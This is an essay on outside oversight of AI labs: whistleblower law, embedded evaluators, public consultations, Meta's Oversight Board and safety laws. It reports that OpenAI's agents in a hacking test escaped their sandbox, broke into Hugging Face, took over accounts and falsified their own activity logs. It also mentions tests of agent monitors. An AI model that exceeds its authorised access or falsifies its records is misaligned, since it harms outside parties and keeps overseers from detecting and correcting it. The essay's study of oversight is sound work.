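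Staff at AI labs published another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a safety team there, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Amodei called for a slower pace days after Coxon resigned. Staff may well have influenced him, but the Hugging Face breach had also become public that summer, so nobody can tell how much effect the letter or the resignation had.

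### Legal protection and employee shares

*Right to Warn* pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks it raised involved legal conduct. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It forbids labs from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe by the same threshold of harm as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The largest labs must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

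The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may leave out an engineer on another team who sees something alarming. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act, not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. European Union law protects a wider group, including contractors, and in some cases allows them to go public, but most of the labs' engineers work outside the EU.

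The second limit mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety employees. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying they had broken company policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which the company disputes. Korbak had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

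Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators. If that is true, the dismissals have made problems harder to detect, whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for them.

Owning shares also affects how employees report safety problems. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of her lab's shares and finds out that a team skipped a safety test. If reporting this delays a launch and lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $100,000. If she keeps quiet and the model later causes a scandal, she could lose much more. Her shares therefore give her a reason to get the problem fixed without telling outsiders. She has the least financial reason to speak up when the harm would fall on other people and nobody would trace it to the lab.

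Employees with shares to sell helped reverse the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023, so a staff vote on releases would be a doubtful safeguard. Asking staff for information is more promising, because one engineer who cares more about safety than about her shares can report a breach of the safety rules even if all her colleagues disagree.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a lab detecting its own serious failure. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack, and some left the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table shows who noticed the problem and who made decisions about it. The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The dates from 27 June to 7 July and OpenAI's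 public disclosure come from Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026). The rest comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or decided |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | A team at OpenAI noticed that models in testing had reached the open internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
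| 4–7 July | Agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents carried out the main attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
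| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company and realised that its own models were probably involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

OpenAI's staff noticed part of the problem 46 days before the main attack. Its responders considered stopping the test 14 days before the attack but did not, so detection was only part of the failure. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers did not understand until July the wider significance of what they had seen in May. Giving more people access to the logs might have led to an earlier warning, but that would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

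Hugging Face detected the attack but could not identify the attacker. It tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the evidence, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it turned to a Chinese model, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The two companies made the connection when OpenAI reported the stolen credentials and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI had found the credentials and might have worked out the cause alone, but Hugging Face's evidence made the link much clearer.

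In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, a German researcher with no access to OpenAI, discovered that the company's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May. He told Reuters that catching this could have prevented the July attack, although he and others found no sign that the probing led to a breach. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had publicized them. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

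The official outside investigation had better access but a narrow scope. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report, published on 26 August, explains how the agents worked together. But the period excluded the most important human decisions before the attack, the warning in May and the advice on 27 June. Even investigators who reach their findings independently can miss the main question if the company chooses the period they examine.

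It is also unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation knew about the earlier warnings. Not For Private Gain quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice formally requested model delays and met no resistance. This is some evidence that the committee can act, but OpenAI hasn't published which internal tests, if any, need the committee's approval. A committee that reviews finished models could easily miss a danger that arises during testing.

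The disclosure did prompt Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI's own rules promise corrective action against itself, but in this lawsuit an outsider with legal power tried to impose consequences.

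### Evaluators inside the labs

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators would see how a lab trains and tests its models, rather than only test a nearly finished model. By December both labs had appointed evaluators, but on very different terms.

Anthropic came closer to keeping its promise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees would get company computers, office space and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic can remove some information, such as customer data and certain details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, according to UA.News'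 *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

At the time, METR was the only evaluator with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November cover shorter and more specific projects, as the table shows.

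| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects which staff they can speak to |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
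| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

None of the four projects has access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that this was a glaring gap, because evaluators learn what they have overlooked by talking with staff. An evaluator looking at test data might never find a message like the one of 27 June, which said that stopping "was not required". Zvi adds that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which he regards as an evaluator's main job.

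OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to widen their access. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. A harsher account, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits the article describes match those in other accounts.

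Evaluators also differ in who pays them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although labs give it free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, is less financially independent. Anthropic pays it directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

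Even METR depends on the labs for access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it acknowledged that it had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. That may have been a reasonable concession to get several competitors to take part, but customers and regulators would want those comparisons.

METR has nevertheless criticised the labs openly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR employees have also spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI testing the systems that monitor agents. METR's *Updates* list several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and more at OpenAI in October, where a Redwood researcher took part in the testing.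 In-house teams had apparently missed these vulnerabilities, so the outside testers improved detection.

### What bank supervisors have that evaluators lack

None of the published agreements lets an evaluator halt training or block a release. Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think the comparison leaves out what makes bank supervision work. They point to three differences:

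- The bank doesn't decide whether to pay the supervisor. A state or a compulsory levy does, so the bank can't cut off the money after a disagreement.
- The supervisor can go from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows each step in advance.
- At the last step the supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product, blocking a dividend or withdrawing the bank's licence.

An evaluator with a desk at the lab and the right to publish has none of these. In their view, this evaluator is an auditor, and an audit comes after training has finished. Publishing can still have some effect, since a critical report might worry customers or prompt a regulator to act. But that takes time, whereas the main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

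Evaluators can also be independent in some respects but not others. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, which has a separate team check software that could endanger astronauts. That team has its own managers and budget and makes its own technical judgements. By these criteria, METR is financially independent of Anthropic and largely independent in its technical work. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

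Amodei himself argued in a June 2026 essay that a government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He would therefore give the state the veto, with evaluators supplying the evidence. This division seems sensible, but until such an agency exists, those who receive the evidence are free to ignore it.

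The collapse of Credit Suisse shows that even a supervisor with money and power can fail. The Swiss regulator FINMA reported in December 2023 that it had conducted 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022, found 382 points that needed action, and rated 113 of them as high or critical risks. The bank still collapsed in March 2023, and the government arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend.

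One reason may be that FINMA's strongest power, withdrawing the bank's licence, was too drastic to use. Doing so to such a large bank could have set off the crisis FINMA wanted to prevent, and FINMA could not impose fines. An evaluator whose only power was to shut down a lab's flagship model would have a similar problem. Smaller powers, such as pausing one test for 48 hours, would be easier to use and therefore more credible as threats. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor to record its decisions not to act, so that others can later question them.

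### Expertise, secrecy and false alarms

Labs can reply that few outsiders know enough to make such decisions, and the Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. Mother Jones reports that three researchers spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 65 hours per researcher, which is more than six working days.

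Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security consultant who makes a similar objection to METR's work at Anthropic. He argues that six people cannot audit a leading lab, whereas large banks have teams of resident inspectors and decades of established practice. He welcomes the arrangement anyway. His objection is a reason to have more evaluators rather than to leave decisions to the lab, but labs compete for the same specialists and can usually pay them more. Relying on a company's own experts has also gone badly in aviation, where the US regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX and two crashes killed 346 people.

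Adding evaluators helps less if they all study records that the lab's models can alter. During the 2026 incident, some agents falsified their own activity logs, so anyone who relied on those logs would have made the same mistake. Evaluators therefore need to be able to collect their own evidence from the lab's computers.

That kind of access makes secrets harder to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with secrets from several labs would be a more attractive target. Secrecy is a good reason to restrict where evaluators keep data and what they publish, but a weaker reason to stop them from reading messages on a company computer in the company's office, the setup METR's team at Anthropic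 uses.

The objection about false alarms is harder to answer, because a supervisor who stops safe work too often will lose support and cost the lab a lot of money. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts like the one on 27 June turned out to be harmless. If one in 50 came before a serious breach that pausing the test would prevent, pausing after every alert would waste 49 pauses for each useful one. Pausing every time would still be worthwhile if a breach did more than 50 times as much harm as a pause.

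For an internal test, that condition seems fairly easy to meet. A short pause delays some researchers, whereas the breach harmed another company and forced OpenAI to rebuild a computing cluster and shut down a family of models. A false alarm does far more harm when it blocks a release that customers are waiting for. The case for letting outsiders stop a lab's work is therefore strongest for dangerous internal tests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has offered them that power over such tests. To limit the harm from mistakes, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend, and a right to a fast appeal for the lab.

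## Public consultations, outside boards and opinion polls

Since 2023, several AI labs have asked the public how their models should behave. These exercises involve far more people than the few evaluators inside the labs, but the participants learn much less about a lab's work. The table lists the main exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | What the company asked for | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
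| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults, matched to the population | Rules for a chatbot, and votes on them | To train a chatbot on the rules |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten research teams with $100,000 each, and the people they recruited | Ways for the public to decide how AI should behave | Nothing binding |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Views on how chatbots should advise people and interact with them | To consider the results |
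| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people from several countries | Rankings of chatbot answers on sensitive subjects | To consider changes to its rules |
| Microsoft AI, 2026 | Anyone who replied within six weeks | Comments on a draft code for its models | To review the comments and publish a revised code |

### A chatbot with rules from the public

Anthropic trains its models partly on a constitution, a set of principles for choosing between possible answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the public supplies the principles. A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers left out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

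Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and most had to vote on 30 before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements. Huang and colleagues then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. They sensibly rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no means of doing so. The exercise accepted only rules for the model, so a demand on the company, such as an outside check before every release, would not have fit.

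To choose among the remaining statements, the researchers' software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, it estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. A statement that 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with would score 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, even though almost 80% of all participants agreed with it. A statement that 86% of each group agreed with would score 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would make the list. Every principle on the list therefore had the estimated support of at least 72% of each group.

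*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this amounts to a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because either group could block a principle it disliked. But the method gives no such protection to a minority too small or scattered to form its own group, and it favours statements that hardly anyone opposes.

Huang and colleagues trained two experimental models that differed only in their constitutions: Anthropic's own, and the public's, cut to the same number of ideas. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's put more weight on impartiality and on answers that are easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about equally well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model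 explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other refused to answer.

People who chatted with both models noticed little difference. They found them about equally helpful. For harmlessness the two were 22 points apart on the Elo scale, which chess players use for rankings, so raters preferred one of them about 53% of the time. (The paper's text and table label this score differently, which leaves some doubt about which model did better.)

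Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, so the public had a small but real influence on a product. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the models obeyed their new rules, and *C3AI* (2025) still described it as an open question how closely such a model follows any particular principle. Without a test for this, the public could help write the rules but could not tell when a model broke them.

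### OpenAI's rankings and Meta's forums

OpenAI's grants paid for developing methods of public consultation more than for answers to specific questions. The teams worked on questions such as when a chatbot should give medical or legal advice. OpenAI said beforehand that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions, at least for the time being. It then set up a small team to use what the grant teams had learned.

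In 2025 OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants ranked possible answers to sensitive questions and gave their reasons. Their preferences mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI alone decided how to respond. It changed some passages, put off other changes and rejected the rest.

Meta used a slower method, a forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts, and researchers surveyed them before and after. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave in a human-like way or remember past conversations, as long as users know. An ordinary survey can't provide such considered opinions. The results also suited Meta, which was about to put such chatbots in its apps, and it is hard to trace any particular product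 decision to the forum.

### Microsoft's comment period

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, published a draft code of conduct for them. The draft is 37 pages long, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Before publishing it, the company consulted academics and business partners and held public focus groups, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). The company also allowed six weeks for open comment.

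This consultation dealt more directly with safety than the earlier ones. The draft forbids models to help with biological or nuclear weapons or with offensive hacking. It also requires them to stay within their authorised scope and to respect attempts to correct them or shut them down. Business customers and users can adjust a model's behaviour but can't override these rules. However, the rules all apply to the model. A model that never resists shutdown is safer only if someone at Microsoft decides to shut it down, and the draft's shutdown rules don't give any outsider the power to require that.

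Microsoft asked for help with what it called the hard parts, including identifying where the language was too loose to evaluate. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* also quotes it asking how "we continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints. That question is worded on the assumption that Microsoft won't slow down, though a respondent could still answer that it should.

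Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a summary of the comments yet, or the revised code it promised for the end of the year. The company's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview carried by The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* that Microsoft would use the code to train its models after the consultation. The revised version is to guide development from 2027. On 17 November, about three weeks after comments closed, Microsoft announced a programming model and a cybersecurity model for a limited group of customers, as The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026) reports. Given the company's timetable, the public's comments could hardly have affected either model.

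None of the five exercises in the table asked participants whether the company should train, release or stop a particular model. A lab could fairly object that decisions about a single release depend on secret test results and can't wait for a public forum, but this objection doesn't apply to the general question of how much risk is acceptable for how much benefit. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, but this is a judgement about values, which a panel of citizens could discuss without seeing any test results.

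### Why labs consult the public

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) asked people in the industry what they hoped to gain from public participation and what got in the way. They interviewed nine people from AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Some saw consultation as an obligation to society, and others as a way to make a product that more people would want. Several said they had to present it to colleagues as a source of revenue.

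The obstacles were mostly mundane. Consultation took time and money before it produced anything, no team was clearly responsible for it, and the staff who organised it got little recognition. Some worried about exploiting disadvantaged communities by collecting their views for marketing. Companies also had little reason to publish what they had learned, and one interviewee thought competitors might benefit from it. General-purpose models made consultation harder, because people can give much clearer opinions about a specific product than about a system with thousands of possible uses.

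One interviewee recalled a project in which the team had to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. A single anecdote doesn't show that this was common, but the risk exists whenever a company that wants a certain answer also pays for the consultation and decides when it is finished.

The study is small and now old. Groves and colleagues sent 47 direct invitations, and the people who accepted were often already interested in participation. Even so, few could describe examples from their own companies, which suggests that labs rarely consulted the public at the time. Some of the obstacles have since weakened. Anthropic's researchers published their anonymised data, and the later exercises at OpenAI and Meta reached people in several countries. But Groves and colleagues also found that participants never gained any power over decisions, and later exercises have not changed that.

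Groves and colleagues compared methods by placing them on Arnstein's ladder. They put surveys and requests for comment at the bottom, as non-participation, and citizens' juries at the top, as citizen power. Both placements are debatable. Arnstein classed attitude surveys as consultation, one rung of tokenism, and Microsoft's comment period may yet improve its code. A citizens' jury has no power if the company can ignore its verdict. The jury on algorithmic decisions that Google DeepMind supported with Britain's Royal Society of Arts was intended for discussion.

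### Meta's Oversight Board

The largest trial of an outside body whose rulings bind a technology company is the Oversight Board, which Meta, then called Facebook, created to review its decisions about what people may post on its social media platforms. The company picked four co-chairs, who helped it choose the other initial members, and announced the first 20 members in May 2020. Members now play a large part in choosing their successors.

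Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the Oversight Board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take this money back because it dislikes a ruling, though it can decline to add more when the money runs out. Outside evaluators at AI labs don't have funding protected in this way.

Users can appeal to the Board and Meta can refer cases to it, but the Board chooses which to hear. Its ruling on whether a post stays up is binding unless complying would break the law. It can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but need not adopt.

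A case from Cambodia shows the difference between the Board's orders and its recommendations. In January 2023 the prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a live video, and Meta left it on Facebook. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. The order affected only one post, but a suspension could have lost Meta the government's goodwill.

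Two members of the Board summarize its record in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and Meta had adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. The percentage comes from the Board itself and, like the repair rates in Bangladesh, counts a small change of wording as much as an expensive reform.

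The Board has decided about three cases a month since its first rulings in January 2021, while Meta removes millions of posts a day. The Board's binding rulings on single posts can therefore have very little direct effect on what people see. Most of its influence has to come through its recommendations, which leave the large decisions to Meta.

Meta has also made important choices without the Board, whose consent it did not need. In 2022 it withdrew a request for the Board's advice on how to treat posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, the Board said that Meta had acted hastily and had published no assessment of the effects on human rights.

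The Board is still better evidence for the enforcement claim than any of the labs' consultations, because a company accepted orders for more than five years from outsiders it couldn't dismiss for an unwelcome decision. It probably helped that each order was easy to obey.

### Would such a board work for AI?

Yoshino and Lemos think that AI labs should set up similar bodies before a disaster forces them to. They regard legislation as necessary but too slow to be enough. Their minimum requirements are:

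- funding that the company can't take back
- members from around the world, with fixed and staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without good cause
- a defined remit and a duty to act, with published reasons for each decision
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public answer from the company to both

They also want the body to judge the company by standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law for this. AI labs have no equally established standard for how much testing a dangerous model needs, so an AI board would probably have to start with the lab's own safety framework. The board would then need protection against the lab rewriting that framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

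Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does badly by these criteria, although Yoshino and Lemos call it innovative. They criticise its one-year terms, its secrecy and the shareholders' powers to override it. They say it has a majority on Anthropic's board, but it had already lost that majority when Kreps resigned in May. They also cite their Oversight Board colleague Suzanne Nossel, who objects that Claude's constitution has no enforcement mechanism and doesn't recognise users' rights.

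The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt a release, a far greater power than the Oversight Board has ever had over Meta's products. But unlike the board, it isn't known to have published a decision with its reasons, so outsiders can't tell how strictly it uses that power.

Critics of the Oversight Board would say that its members are recommending a weak model. From 2020 onwards, a group of academics and campaigners called the Real Facebook Oversight Board complained that the official board lacked the power to deal with the harm Facebook did. The same complaint about an AI board would be that it might spend years ruling on single chatbot answers while the lab alone decided which models to build. Yoshino and Lemos concede that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but argue that restraining a powerful private company is the same problem in both cases.

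The comparison is weakest where mistakes are hard to reverse. If the Board takes two months over a post, Meta can still restore it, and the harm is usually modest. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo a cyberattack the model has already carried out. An AI board would therefore have to rule before a release, under time pressure, on evidence the lab supplies. The Oversight Board has a faster procedure, which it used in December 2023 to rule on two posts about the war between Israel and Hamas within about two weeks. That would be quick enough for most release decisions but much too slow for the attack on Hugging Face, so a board would not replace the emergency stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest.

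Yoshino and Lemos are also describing an institution they belong to. They admit that it is "far from perfect", and the Board's refusals and defeats are easy to find, but people who have left it might draw different lessons.

### What the public wants

Recent polls suggest that Americans want more control over AI than they have. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. She also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". She does not give the sample sizes or the full questions, and small changes in wording can change such results considerably.

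The first two results illustrate the difficulty, because more people supported a pause than regulation, even though a pause is more drastic and would presumably need a law to enforce it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 6% of them wanted a pause but not immediate federal regulation. Perhaps they distrust the federal government, or the mention of safeguards made a pause sound more reasonable. The pause question also combined AI and data centres, so someone who doesn't mind AI but dislikes a data centre planned nearby could have said yes.

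The Quinnipiac wording is better in one respect, because it mentions a downside, slower AI development. But that downside is vague, and most respondents would barely notice it. Support might be lower if pollsters asked people whether they would give up a chatbot they use every day or wait longer for a cure for a disease.

Austin concludes that the vast majority would refuse the trade Altman describes, but the polls don't quite establish this. A person can want independent safety standards and still think some harm is acceptable given the benefits, as people do with cars. The polls do support her more modest complaint that a few executives and officials are deciding the matter without asking the public.

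It's also unclear whom the public would rather have in charge. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. Opinions may have changed since the incidents of 2026. If they haven't, neither self-regulation nor an ordinary government agency would start with much public trust, which is some reason to look for bodies independent of both.

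Support in a poll is different from buy-in. The 86% who want safety standards would not have to follow them, and they give up nothing by saying yes. National polls include too few of the people who would have to follow the standards, such as an engineer whose launch is delayed and her chief executive, to measure what they think. To learn about buy-in, a pollster would have to ask a lab's staff whether they would accept a six-month delay to their own product, and then see what they did when the delay came.

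Public support can still affect enforcement through politics. Legislators who know that most voters want safety standards have a reason to pass a law and pay for inspectors. But a poll doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and Olson's point about lobbying applies to voters who only mildly support the standards.

### Consultation without power

After exercises like these, Anthropic adopted a principle, OpenAI revised its Model Spec and Meta accepted most of the Board's advice at least in part. The usual objection is that such exercises make a company look democratic and change nothing, a worry that some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed shared and called "participation washing". These examples show that the objection is too strong as a general claim, but it is much closer to the truth for decisions about training and release.

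Olken's experiment partly supports the objection, since direct votes raised villagers' satisfaction much more than they changed the decisions. If consultation works like this, a lab could gain public acceptance without making its models any safer. Consultation might even make them less safe, because a reassured public puts less pressure on legislators. Responsible Care seems to have helped the chemical industry's reputation in a similar way.

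The objection doesn't apply to a company that wants to know what people think and would act on the answer. But outsiders can't tell such a company from one that only wants good publicity, because both run the same kind of forum and publish the same kind of report.

A recorded commitment would help to tell them apart. Before consulting anyone, the company would publish which decision was still open, who would make it and when the company would answer each proposal by. Afterwards it would publish its answers, and someone outside the company would check whether it had carried them out. Microsoft could still do part of this by publishing the main suggestions next to its replies and explaining whether its November cybersecurity model would have met the revised code. The outside check matters because an organisation's own records can make it look better than it is, as the buyers' records did in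 Boudreau's trial.

### Citizens' councils

A more ambitious proposal is to let randomly chosen citizens decide some questions themselves. The researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed this for social media companies in 2021. A company would pay a representative group of people to study a difficult policy question, hear from experts and affected groups, and recommend an answer. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is some evidence that non-experts can handle a technical subject this way, though the city appointed its members rather than choosing them by lot.

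A council has to be fairly large to be broad. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen council of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members. For a council of 100, the chance is 0.6%. Organisers can also reserve places for particular groups, but then someone has to decide which groups get them. People with demanding jobs or small children often decline the invitation, and random selection does little to prevent this.

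Governments have tried such councils with and without a firm commitment to act. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia gave about 160 residents, nearly all of them chosen by lot, most of a year to study its voting system. The government had promised to put their proposal to a referendum, and did so in 2005. Almost 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% the government required, so the old system stayed.

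In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot worked on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021, the members rated the government's response about three out of ten.

The Canadian council had more power than the French one, even though the Canadian citizens lost and the French citizens got part of what they wanted. The Canadian government had committed itself to one definite step that anyone could verify, whereas Macron's promise left him room to reinterpret it. The French public could see that he had gone back on his promise, which was embarrassing for him, but the council had no way to make him keep it.

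An AI lab could make a promise like the Canadian one by agreeing with a state official, as OpenAI did over its safety committee, not to release a model above a stated capability level until a citizens' council has approved the general level of risk. If the council and the lab disagreed, the release would automatically wait. The council would vote perhaps once a year on how much risk to accept, and experts would judge whether each model stayed within that limit. This would give the public real power over one value judgement while leaving urgent and technical decisions to people who can make them quickly.

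Labs have a reason to refuse, because a council might set a limit that no profitable model could meet, while competitors without a council could carry on as before. The first lab to accept would take a risk that none of the consultations so far has involved.

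## AI safety commitments and laws compared by who wrote them

A rule that binds every lab at once spares any single lab the risk of going first. Since 2023, governments have looked for such rules through voluntary company commitments and through law. The table lists ten of the results. Officials wrote the first five alone or with the companies concerned. Many more people gave input on the other five before the text was final.

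| Instrument | Who drafted it | Who else had a say | Binding? | Who checks | Sanction | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House and leading companies | Other governments | No | Nobody | None | Average score of 53% on public evidence |
| US reporting duty, 2024 | White House and Commerce Department | Industry groups, which objected | Yes, until January 2025 | Commerce Department | Fines or prison under a 1950 law | Not public |
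| Seoul commitments, 2024 | British and South Korean governments, with companies | Few others | No | Nobody officially | None | 12 of 20 companies published a safety framework |
| White House accord, 2026 | White House and six companies | Nobody else, as far as is known | No | An auditor that each company hires | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
| US demand for incident reports, 2026 | Federal officials | Consultation still under way | Officials claim so | Super Intelligence Force | None announced | Unknown |
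| EU code of practice, 2025 | 13 independent experts | About 1,000 participants | No, but the AI Act behind it is | European Commission | Fines under the Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | No fine publicly known |
| California SB 53, 2025 | State legislators | Expert group, companies, campaigners | Yes | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | Little public evidence |
| California SB 813, 2026 | State legislators | Companies and campaigners | Yes | Private bodies under state oversight | Untested | Too early to tell |
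| California AB 1405, 2026 | State legislators | Companies and campaigners | Yes, on auditors | State officials | Untested | Too early to tell |
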